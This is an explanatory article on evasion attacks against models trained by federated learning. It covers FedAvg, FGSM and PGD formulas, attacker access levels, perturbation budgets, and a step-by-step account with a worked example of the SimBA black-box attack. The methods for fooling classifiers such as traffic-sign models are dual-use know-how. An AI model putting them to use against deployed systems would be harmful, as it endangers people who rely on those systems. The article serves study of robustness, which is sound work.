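# Evasion attacks on models trained by federated learning

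## Federated learning and attacks at test time

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a global model. Clients may be phones, hospitals, banks or factories. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google has since used the method to suggest the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard, and Apple has used it to recognise the phrase "Hey Siri".

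An evasion attack happens after training. Without changing the model, the attacker alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Models trained in a single data centre are also vulnerable, but federated learning changes who holds copies of the model and who holds pieces of its training data, and an attacker can use either the copies or the data.

### One round of training

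Training runs in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical one. The server picks some of the available clients; a phone usually qualifies only when it is idle, charging and on wi-fi. The server sends these clients the current model weights and a training program. Each client then improves the weights on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. At each step it takes a small batch b of examples and replaces the weights w with w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where ℓ is the loss (a number that grows as the model's answers get worse), ∇ℓ is its gradient and η is the learning rate. After many steps the client returns its result, and the server averages the results and starts the next round. A phone application might involve 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds. When the clients are organisations, there are typically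 2 to 100 of them, and most take part in every round.

The standard combining rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

wᵗ⁺¹ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖᵗ⁺¹

wₖᵗ⁺¹ denotes client k's weights at the end of round t, nₖ is the number of training examples it holds, and n is the total across all clients in the average. A client with 600 images therefore counts twice as much as one with 300. If every client made one pass over its data as a single batch, the rule would reduce to ordinary gradient descent with one step per round, which needs very many rounds. FedAvg reduces communication by letting clients take many steps per round. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still lists it as the most widely used rule.

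The drawback of long local training is that client models drift apart when their data differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's examples come from the same distribution, and non-IID otherwise, for instance when one hospital sees mostly children. Researchers rarely have real federated data, so they usually split a public dataset and control how uneven the split is with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five clients. For one class of image, the draw might be 0.15, 0.52, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.03, so the second client gets 52% of that class and the fifth gets 3%. The experimenter repeats the draw for every class.

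A parameter, written α in most papers and β in some, sets how uneven the shares are. With five clients, the average share is always 20%, but its standard deviation is about 33 percentage points at α = 0.1, 16 at α = 1 and 2 at α = 100. Nguyen and colleagues call values of α up to 0.1 extremely non-IID, values from about 0.3 to 1 moderate, and values of 100 or more nearly IID. They also warn that a fixed α mainly varies the class proportions. Real clients also differ in how much data they have and how often they participate, among other things, and results on Dirichlet splits can overestimate accuracy in real deployments. Alternatives include giving each client a fixed number of classes or splitting the data along natural boundaries, such as by writer in a handwriting dataset.

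### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Suppose several car makers train a shared model to recognise traffic signs. A client can poison the model by labelling its stop signs "speed limit 80" before local training, or by directly altering the weights it sends back. The averaged model then gets worse at recognising stop signs for every car maker. A backdoor is a narrower form of poisoning in which the client relabels only stop signs that carry a particular mark, such as a yellow sticker. The finished model works normally until somebody puts such a sticker on a real stop sign.

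An evasion attack can occur even if every client trained honestly. For example, an attacker can slightly change the pixel values in a photograph of a stop sign at test time until the trained model classifies it as "speed limit 80". The model's weights do not change, and it still classifies unaltered photographs correctly. Kumar, Mitra and Mohan (2024), in *Revamping Federated Learning Security from a Defender’s Perspective*, illustrate this attack with a traffic-sign classifier and noise added to the test image. Confusingly, they call it "evasion data poisoning" because the attacker corrupts the test set.

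The same noise can be used for evasion or poisoning. M-SimBA builds a perturbation from a model's outputs, which an attacker can add to test images for evasion. The experiments in *Precision Guided Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) instead added M-SimBA noise to the training data, at one sample per batch, which made it a poisoning attack. With no defence in place, it succeeded more often than label flipping.

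Poisoning attacks have drawn far more research than evasion attacks. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, consider these priorities wrong, because in much of the poisoning research the attacker controls up to 10% or even 25% of all clients. For a keyboard app with billions of users, that would mean millions of compromised phones. An evasion attacker can work alone and needs no influence over training.

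### Finding an adversarial input

Let f(x; w) be the model's output for input x, and y the correct label. An adversarial input is x + δ, where the perturbation δ solves, or roughly solves, this problem:

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ; w), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

To make the model predict a wrong label, the attacker raises the loss, which increases as the model's confidence in the correct label y falls. The attacker uses the loss because it is smooth, whereas the predicted label changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change to the input, as measured by some norm. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε; under L2, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so it raises the loss for y, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for the particular label the attacker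 wants.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the problem in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; w), y))

The symbol ∇ₓ denotes the gradient with respect to the input. The attack changes the input while the weights stay fixed, the reverse of training. Each entry of the gradient gives the effect of one pixel on the loss, and sign keeps only its direction, +1 or −1. The formula treats the loss as linear near x. Under that approximation, the loss rises most when every pixel moves as far as the L∞ budget allows in the direction that raises it. In the best-known example, retold in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after an unnoticeable change to the image.

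Real losses curve, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₛ₊₁ = Π( xₛ + a · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₛ; w), y)) ), starting from x₀ = x

Here s is the step number, a is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For the L∞ norm, this means clipping. If a pixel starts at 0.50 with ε = 0.03 and a = 0.01, three steps in the same direction bring it to 0.53, and a fourth leaves it there. Many versions start from a random point inside the budget instead of x. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, it increases the loss. FGSM is the special case of one step with a = ε.

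### Who can see what

Both formulas contain w, so an attacker without the weights cannot compute them for the target model. An attack is called white-box if the attacker knows the weights, grey-box if they know a related model, and black-box if they see at most the model's outputs. Four attacker positions matter in federated learning.

| Attacker | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
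| Outsider with query access | The model's answers to inputs they send | Try small changes and keep those that hurt (black-box) |
| Outsider with a substitute model | Another model for the same task, or data to train one | Run PGD on the substitute and try the result on the target (grey-box) |
| Participating client | Its own data and, unless software hides it, the model in each round it joins | Run PGD on the received weights, or train a substitute (white-box or grey-box) |
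| Server | The global model in every round | Run PGD on the exact model (white-box) |

A client such as a phone that last took part in round 300 of 1,000 has received real model weights, but they are out of date. Avent and colleagues call this "stale whitebox" access. Li, Guo and colleagues call it grey-box access and regard it as the most general case in federated learning.

An attacker's assumed knowledge does not always match their position. Kumar and colleagues place their attacker at the central server but study black-box attacks. A real attacker there would have the model's weights and could do more damage.

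### Do clients really hold the model?

Avent and colleagues argue that federated learning makes white-box attacks more likely. An ordinary online service can keep its model on its own machines and return only answers. A federated server has to send the weights to clients so they can train, and any malicious client may end up with them. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021), a survey, likewise notes that an evasion attack that is black-box for an outsider becomes white-box for somebody inside the network. On this view, a defence that stops only black-box attacks does not protect against the most likely attackers.

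Li, Gao and Wang (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* that users of a deployed product such as Gboard take part in training by installing an app, and that the provider can encrypt or encapsulate the training inside it. To get the global model, an attacker would have to break into the app or intercept and decrypt its traffic. Li, Gao and Wang consider this much harder than the attack they study, in which the attacker behaves as an honest client, keeps the training data, and later uses it to train a substitute model.

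Direct evidence on Gboard goes against Li and colleagues. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) used Gboard's actual next-word model, a recurrent network with a vocabulary of 9,502 words, which the paper reports was extracted from the app. The model's design and parameter values were both available, and it served as the starting global model in experiments on recovering users' typed text. The paper studies privacy rather than evasion, but a white-box evasion attack needs the same weights. Li and colleagues concede that hacking the app would expose the model, so the remaining dispute is over how many attackers would do it. One successful extraction by academics suggests that a defender shouldn't rely on that number being small.

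Hiding the weights properly is possible in principle. Avent and colleagues discuss secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor whose contents even the device's owner cannot read, but many phones lack them or have ones too weak for training. Encrypted computation could conceal the model during training, but it requires much more computation. It helps less once the model runs on the phone, because the phone must then hold the decryption key. Anyone with full control of a device that runs the finished model can therefore read its weights, whether or not they took part in training.

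Xiong and colleagues also study a black-box setting, but it arises differently. Their attacker is a current or former client that knows its own local model, but the victim's model was fitted to different data, so its weights differ. This requires clients to keep personalised models. If all clients use the same global model, a client that can read its latest copy also has the victim's model.

How much weight to give each threat model depends on the clients. A hospital that runs the training code on its own servers can presumably read the model it receives, so white-box access is the natural assumption. For phone apps, an attacker with only data or queries is a realistic case to study, though not the worst one.

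### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is that share after a stated attack has altered the inputs within a stated budget. Kumar and colleagues measure an attack's harm by its impact on utility, U, which is accuracy before the attack minus accuracy under it, in percentage points. A model that falls from 92% to 40% has U = 52. Other papers call the same drop the attack success rate. A poor model can also have a small U. For example, a ten-class model that guesses at random scores about 10% with or without an attack, so its U is near zero.

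Attacks through a substitute also need a measure of how well they transfer to the target. Li and colleagues consider only images that both models classified correctly before the attack and that the substitute misclassified after it. They define the transfer rate as the share of these images that also fool the target. If 750 images meet these conditions and 600 of them fool the target, the transfer rate is 80%. The measure leaves out images on which the attack failed to fool the substitute, so the rate can be high even when the overall damage is modest. Xiong and colleagues instead measure transfer by the gap between the two models' losses on the same adversarial input, with a smaller gap meaning better transfer. But the gap is also small when the attack fails on both models.

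Robust accuracy is meaningful only for a stated budget ε, the limit on how much an attack may change an image. At ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy, and it collapses when the budget is large enough to turn any picture into any other. Li and colleagues tested federated networks without any defence and found a robust accuracy of 0.05% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and 13.42% on ImageNet200. These two figures can't be compared, because the budget was 8/255 of the pixel range on CIFAR-10 but only 2/255 on ImageNet200.

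The choice of attack matters as much as the perturbation budget. Ten steps of PGD on the CIFAR-10 network's own weights cut its accuracy from about 90% to 0.05%. With the same budget, accuracy was 0.15% when Li and colleagues computed the perturbations on a second federated model, and 24.28% when they used a centrally trained one. Running only the last test could have made the network look partly robust.

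Robustness is defined by the worst perturbation inside the budget, which no practical attack is certain to find. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a stronger attack may lower the measurement. Avent and colleagues note that many published defences gave only a superficial sense of security. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs, has held up better, but typically only against the type of perturbation used in training.

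## How large a perturbation may be

A model receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 3,072 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, which is why researchers often write perturbation budgets as fractions of 255. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range.

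The L∞ norm measures only the largest single change, so changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives the same norm as changing one value by that amount. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so every change adds to it. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change every value in the image by about 2.3/255, or a single value by half the full range.

### Converting one limit into the other

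For any perturbation of an image with d values, the two norms obey

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The L2 and L∞ norms of a perturbation are equal when only one value changes. For a given L∞ norm, the L2 norm is largest when every value changes by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. FGSM comes close to this maximum because it changes nearly every value by the full limit.

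The maximum grows with the size of the image. The input sizes below are the ones Kumar and colleagues used, plus the original size of CIFAR-10 images.

| Input | Number of values | Largest L2 change under L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten character, 32×32, grey | 1,024 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 image, 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 1.74 |
| Traffic sign, 150×150, colour | 67,500 | 8.15 |
| CIFAR-10 image enlarged to 224×224 | 150,528 | 12.17 |

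Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels adds no detail, but it multiplies by seven the largest L2 change that a given L∞ limit allows. An L2 limit is therefore hard to interpret without the input size.

Converting an L∞ limit to an L2 limit does not make the two interchangeable. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 limit of 1.74 permits everything that an L∞ limit of 8/255 permits, but it also lets the attacker change one value from 0 to 1. To guarantee that no value changes by more than 8/255, the L2 limit would have to be no more than 0.031. If the L2 limit is between 0.031 and 1.74, each limit allows some perturbations that the other forbids, so robust accuracy under one does not determine robust accuracy under the other.

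### What people notice

Without a limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a speed-limit sign, and the model would be right to change its answer. A perturbation budget is meant to prevent this. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the usual assumption, often left implicit, that people cannot tell the altered image from the original if the perturbation has a small norm. A weaker requirement is that the image still shows the same thing. A stop sign with plainly visible noise meets this requirement if everybody still reads the sign correctly.

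Sen, Zhu and colleagues tested the stronger assumption on people in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019). Participants saw a 299 × 299 pixel photograph of a panda, macaw or cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until the picture first looked different. The researchers applied ten kinds of perturbation to each photograph, including FGSM and PGD noise. Their analysis included only the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check.

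Neither the L2 norm nor the L∞ norm reliably measured how noticeable a perturbation was. In a macaw image with pixel values from 0 to 255, the median participant noticed PGD noise at an L2 norm of about 1,049, but noticed a uniform shift of all values towards mid-grey only at about 4,402. In a cat image, the median participant noticed a large rectangle of altered pixels at an L∞ norm of 12 steps out of 255, and a small one at 35.

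A further comparison ruled out all pixel norms as measures of how noticeable a perturbation is. One perturbation changed 288 red values scattered over the cat photograph, and another changed 288 red values around the cat's eyes. When both change their values by the same amount, every pixel norm gives them the same size, because pixel norms ignore position. But the median participant noticed the change around the eyes at 37 steps and the scattered one at 62.

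These measurements also give no support for treating the common limit of 8/255 as invisible. The PGD noise that people noticed on the macaw had a root-mean-square change of only about 2/255 across the photograph's 268,203 values. Noise that changed every value by the full 8/255 would be about four times as strong. However, the participants had the advantage of flipping back to the original, which a real inspector may not have. Noise may also be easier or harder to see in small CIFAR-10 pictures than in large photographs.

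A limit on the norm can also exclude changes that people would miss. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which is hard to see but has a large norm because almost every pixel takes on a neighbour's value. Conversely, removing a few important edges can change what people see while keeping the norm small. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) collected human ratings of adversarial images and likewise concluded that L0 (the number of altered values), L2 and L∞ do not match human judgement.

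Sen and colleagues also tried other measures, including a standard index of structural similarity and distances between a neural network's internal representations, but none matched their participants' judgements. The 3-norm, which cubes the changes where L2 squares them, came closest.

### How RobustBench fixed the limits

Researchers still use norms largely out of convention. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

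The limits varied widely between studies. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists influential studies of why attacks transfer between models. Among those that used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one allowed an L2 change of 0.25, another an L2 change of 15 and a third an L∞ change of 16/255.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, limits perturbations to L∞ 8/255 or L2 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to L∞ 4/255 on ImageNet. It took these limits from earlier literature, which had chosen them to meet the weaker of the two requirements, that the true label stay the same. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD and one black-box attack. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous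 ones.

Fixed limits make models comparable, but the comparison isn't necessarily realistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at L∞ 8/255 changes images so strongly that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. On this view, a model's low score on RobustBench may overstate the danger to a system that screens its inputs. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to small norm-bounded changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, so a model can pass their common test and still fail on a rotated picture, for example.

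An attack's success also depends on the model it targets. Djilani and colleagues report that LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded on 87.39% of images against an undefended model but on only 2.17% against one with a defence from 2020. Studies that all used the same perturbation limit would still have missed this difference if they had attacked only undefended models.

### Limits in federated experiments

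Federated studies follow the RobustBench limits only in part.

| Study | Inputs | Limit | Largest L2 change on a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet200 | L∞ 2/255 | does not apply |
| Zimmer and Karame | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | L∞ 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Kim and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, celebrity photographs, news articles | L2 4.5 | 4.5, or roughly 1 if the pixels were normalised |
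| Kumar and colleagues | Traffic signs, handwritten characters, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | L2 threshold µ | no value published |

The substitute-model experiments are the easiest to compare. Li and colleagues used the RobustBench limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, as did Zimmer and Karame (2026) in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*. Zimmer and Karame also used 8/255 on ImageNet, which is twice the RobustBench limit for that dataset. Their distributed models resemble standard federated ones in that each member trains on separate data, but the system averages the members' outputs, whereas FedAvg averages their weights.

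*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) studied clients who attack other clients, with an L2 limit of 4.5. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this was nine times the RobustBench L2 limit and 2.6 times 1.74, the largest L2 distance that an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image. However, many programs normalise pixels before training by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is roughly 0.2 to 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. If the limit applied to normalised pixels, it was only about 0.9 to 1.1 on the original scale, well below 1.74.

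Kim and colleagues do not state which scale they used. Their published code, *pFedDef v1*, takes its data loading from an earlier project, and its documentation does not make the scale clear. Depending on the scale, their attacker could perturb inputs either much more or much less than an attacker limited to L∞ 8/255. Ranking their robust accuracies against those of Li and colleagues would be unreliable until someone checks the scale in the code.

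The step size also constrains the attack by Kim and colleagues. They ran ten PGD steps, and by their formula each step moves a value by at most 0.01, so no value can move by more than 0.1. Without the L2 limit of 4.5, the L2 change on a CIFAR-10 image could reach at most 5.5. Even if every value kept moving in the same direction, the limit would not take effect until the ninth step, so raising it alone would have made little difference to the attack.

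The same limit of 4.5 applied to news articles, which a language model had first turned into lists of numbers. The attack changes those numbers rather than the words. Nobody reads such a list, and an altered one need not correspond to any possible article. The limit still caps how far the attack can move the input, but it doesn't indicate whether a person would notice the change.

For M-SimBA, Kumar and colleagues accept a perturbation only if its L2 norm stays below µ. They describe the result as imperceptible but give no value for µ. Their formal definitions assume that every image has been rescaled to an L2 norm of 1, so µ is a fraction of the image's norm. On a uniformly mid-grey image, changing every value by 8/255 would correspond to µ ≈ 0.06. Without the value of µ, readers can't tell whether a large fall in accuracy comes from an effective attack or a high threshold.

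The symbol ε can also mislead here. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced M-SimBA, uses ε for the size of one step, not the limit on the total change. It reports that success fell as ε rose, because large steps overshoot. Raising the limit on the total change could not reduce an ideal attacker's success, because the attacker could leave part of it unused.

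### How many queries the attacker may send

A black-box attacker who learns from the model's answers also needs a query budget, which limits how many inputs they may send for each image. Queries cost money and take time, and an unusual burst of them may alert the operator. Zimmer and Karame allowed 500 queries per image.

If an attack needs about 2,000 queries to make a model misclassify a typical image, the model looks robust under a cap of 500 queries and defenceless under a cap of 10,000, although neither the model nor the perturbation limit has changed. Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues show the same tendency on German traffic signs, where SimBA and M-SimBA succeeded more often as the number of iterations rose. Iterations are not the same as queries, however, because an iteration that first tries adding a change and then tries subtracting it can use two queries.

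A query cap restricts an attack that tests one value at a time much more on a large image than on a small one. In 500 queries, such an attack can try at most 500 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, about 16%, but less than 1% of the values in a 150×150 traffic sign image. However, the larger image allows a bigger L2 change under the same L∞ limit.

The two budgets can also constrain each other. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that T steps of size ε in SimBA produce an L2 change of at most √T · ε, so a cap on steps also limits the size of the perturbation. Kumar and colleagues' version of M-SimBA has an explicit size threshold, µ, but no stated query cap. Its published procedure runs until the model makes a mistake, so it would never end on an image that no perturbation below µ can make the model misclassify. Any working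 program therefore needs a stopping point, which affects the measured success.

### What share of the inputs the attacker alters

Most robustness tests attack every image they score. Zimmer and Karame drew 1,000 test images at random and attacked them all, which saves computation and adds a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues instead attacked 30%, 50% or 100% of the test images.

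If accuracy is an average over the whole test set and the attacker picks images at random, then

U = s × (clean accuracy − robust accuracy)

where s is the attack share and U is the impact on utility. Take a model with 90% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy. Attacking every image gives U = 80, but attacking 30% of them gives U = 24. The second figure could pass for a weak attack or a good defence, although the attack does just as much damage to each image it touches. Dividing U by s makes the two comparable again.

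Accuracy over a test set can fall by no more than the share of images altered, so altering 30% of them can lower it by at most 30 points. Yet Kumar and colleagues report falls of 49.55 to 79.55 points at that share for undefended models on German traffic signs. These figures cannot be averages over a test set in which the other 70% of images stayed unaltered.

It is unclear whether U was computed over only the attacked images or over the whole set, and neither reading fits both datasets. If only the attacked images were scored, the share attacked should hardly matter. That holds with three clients that have equal amounts of data, where U is 49.55 at 30% and 53.25 at 100%, but not on CIFAR-10 with 40 of 100 clients per round, where U rises from 27.37 to 58.53. The CIFAR-10 result looks more like an average over the whole set, but attacking a random 30% should then have given a U of only about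 18. The results at 100% are the safest to compare with other studies, because both ways of scoring give the same number at that share.

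## The SimBA attack, built from a model's answers

An outsider without a model's weights cannot run PGD on it. But many models return a probability for every class along with the label, and these probabilities show whether a small change to the input brought the model closer to a mistake. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Simple Black-box Attack, or SimBA, which uses only this information. SimBA takes fewer than 20 lines of code, and later studies often use it as a baseline.

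### One direction at a time

The attacker first chooses a set of directions and a number ε, which is the size of a single step, not the limit on the total change. A direction q is a pattern of changes to the image, with one entry for each of the image's values. The set must be orthonormal, meaning every direction has length 1 and any two are at right angles. In the simplest such set, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel.

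1. Send the unaltered image x and note the probability of the true class y.
2. Pick at random a direction q that the attack has not yet tried.
3. Send x + δ + εq, where δ is the perturbation so far (zero at the start). If the probability of y falls, add εq to δ and skip step 4.
4. Otherwise send x + δ − εq. If the probability of y falls, subtract εq from δ. If it does not, discard the direction.
5. Stop if y is no longer the most probable class. If it still is, return to step 2.

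The attack does not search for the best direction. Guo and colleagues reason that natural images tend to lie close to a decision boundary, the border between inputs the model assigns to different classes, so an attacker can reach it without choosing directions carefully. Using each direction only once prevents a later step from undoing an earlier one. For a targeted attack, the attacker keeps the changes that raise the probability of the desired label. M-SimBA, the variant by Kumar and colleagues, instead raises the probability of whichever wrong class is currently most likely.

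### A worked example with four pixels

In this example, a model with two classes classifies an image of four grey pixels. The model computes a score s and gives the true class the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so it predicts the true class when s is above zero. The pixels have weights 1, −2, 0.5 and 3, and the score starts at 1.0. The attacker sees only the probabilities, not the weights or the score. With ε = 0.2 and the pixels taken in order, the attack runs as follows.

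| Query | Change tried | Score | Probability of true class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 1.0 | 73.1% | Starting point |
| Trial 1 | Pixel 1, +0.2 | 1.2 | 76.9% | Rejected |
| Trial 2 | Pixel 1, −0.2 | 0.8 | 69.0% | Kept |
| Trial 3 | Pixel 2, +0.2 | 0.4 | 59.9% | Kept |
| Trial 4 | Pixel 3, +0.2 | 0.5 | 62.2% | Rejected |
| Trial 5 | Pixel 3, −0.2 | 0.3 | 57.4% | Kept |
| Trial 6 | Pixel 4, +0.2 | 0.9 | 71.1% | Rejected |
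| Trial 7 | Pixel 4, −0.2 | −0.3 | 42.6% | Kept, and the label changes |

The label flips after seven trial queries, or eight queries counting the first. All four pixels have moved by 0.2, so the L2 change is √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4. If the attack had randomly picked pixels 4, 2 and 1 in that order, it would have needed only five trials and an L2 change of 0.35.

An attacker who knew the weights could have changed each pixel in proportion to its weight and crossed the boundary with an L2 change of just over 0.265. SimBA treats a pixel with weight 0.5 the same as one with weight 3, so it uses queries and perturbation on changes that have little effect on the model's output. Its final perturbation here is exactly the one FGSM would produce with an L∞ limit of 0.2, because in a linear model the sign of each weight determines which way to move each pixel, and SimBA found those signs by trial.

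### The bound on the total change

After T accepted steps, the perturbation is

δ = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_T q_T

where each α is either +ε or −ε. Its squared L2 norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼ(qᵢ · qⱼ) over all pairs i and j. Different directions are at right angles, so qᵢ · qⱼ = 0 unless i = j, in which case it is 1. Only the squares remain:

‖δ‖₂² = α₁² + α₂² + … + α_T² = Tε²

The L2 change is therefore ε√T before clipping to valid pixel values, which can only shrink it. A hundred steps of 0.2 move the image by at most 2, whereas a hundred steps of that size in the same direction could move it by 20.

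Halving ε allows four times as many steps within the same L2 limit, but the attacker would probably not need that many. Guo and colleagues found that the average fall in probability is almost proportional to ε, so an attacker who halves ε should need about twice as many steps, and therefore more queries, but end with an L2 change about 30% smaller.

The bound does not cover the L∞ norm. With single-pixel directions, every altered value changes by the full ε. Guo and colleagues used ε = 0.2, which on the usual 0–1 scale is 51/255, more than six times the common L∞ limit of 8/255. Their results therefore do not show how SimBA performs under that limit.

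### Pixels or broad waves

Guo and colleagues also tried directions from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. The transform writes each colour channel as a sum of cosine waves. The lowest frequencies are broad waves that brighten one part of the picture and darken another, and the highest alternate from pixel to pixel. The DCT version of the attack, SimBA-DCT, starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another thirty-second whenever it has tried all the directions available. Each step slightly changes nearly every value in the channel, whereas a step in the pixel version changes one value a lot.

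On a photograph from ImageNet, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true class's probability for 98% of low-frequency directions, but only 73% of single-pixel directions. The attack wastes two queries on each direction that fails. The low-frequency steps also lowered the probability more on average.

Restricting the search to broad waves can make the attack fail, because some images have no adversarial perturbation made only of such waves. In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT had failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on every image. The DCT version also loses its advantage on small images. On CIFAR-10, it needed 353 queries on average and the pixel version needed 322, and both succeeded every time.

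### How SimBA compared with other attacks

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had labelled correctly. These are the untargeted results, some of which Guo and colleagues took from earlier papers.

| Attack | What it sees | Average queries | Average L2 change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
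| Opt-attack | Label | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% |
| Low Frequency Boundary Attack | Label | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| QL-attack | Probabilities | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits-TD | Probabilities | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | Probabilities | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | Probabilities | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

A few images that needed many queries raise the averages. The median image took 944 queries with SimBA and 582 with SimBA-DCT. By the formula ε√T, an L2 change of 3.98 corresponds to about 400 accepted steps, so the pixel version altered fewer than 0.3% of the values in a 224×224 colour photograph. Targeted attacks were harder. SimBA needed 7,899 queries on average and an L2 change of 9.53.

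These results were a large advance in 2019, but SimBA is no longer a strong attack. Square Attack, published in 2020, generally needs fewer queries. Like SimBA, it tries random changes and keeps those that help, but it changes a whole square of pixels at once and starts from vertical stripes, to which image networks are sensitive.

A comparison on federated models supports the same conclusion. In *Design and Implementation of a Black-box Robustness Analysis Module*, a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, Li (2024) ran four query attacks on models trained for ten rounds. With five clients and a central server, accuracy changed as follows.

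| Attack | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| SimBA | 84.6% | 30.9% |
| Square Attack | 9.6% | 19.1% |
| Boundary Attack | 4.7% | 18.4% |
| HopSkipJump (L2) | 4.9% | 17.4% |

SimBA barely affected the digit classifier. Li found that the attack did lower the true class's probability, but by only 0.006 on average. In one example, the model gave the correct digit a probability of 96.5% and the runner-up 1.5%, a gap too large for a few small pixel changes to close. Li used the same attack settings on every dataset, so larger steps or more iterations might have worked much better.

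Differences of a few points between the thesis's accuracy figures mean little. In one CIFAR-10 setting without a central server, accuracy was 67.1% before SimBA and 73.1% after it. SimBA accepts only steps that make the correct answer less likely, so it should not be able to raise accuracy. The two figures probably come from different training runs or test samples. The low accuracies after Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump are also hard to interpret without the perturbation sizes, because both attacks start from an image that is already misclassified.

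### When the model returns only a label

In the four-pixel example, the score starts at 1.0, and no single change of 0.2 moves it by more than 0.6. An attacker running SimBA with only labels would therefore get the same label for all eight single-pixel changes and have no reason to keep any of them.

Labels become informative close to the decision boundary. Suppose the attacker has found that lowering pixel 4 by 0.4 changes the label. The attacker then tries 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, and finds that the boundary lies between 0.3 and 0.35. With pixel 4 lowered by 0.35, the score is −0.05, and raising pixel 1 by only 0.1 restores the original label. The attacker now knows that pixel 1 should go down.

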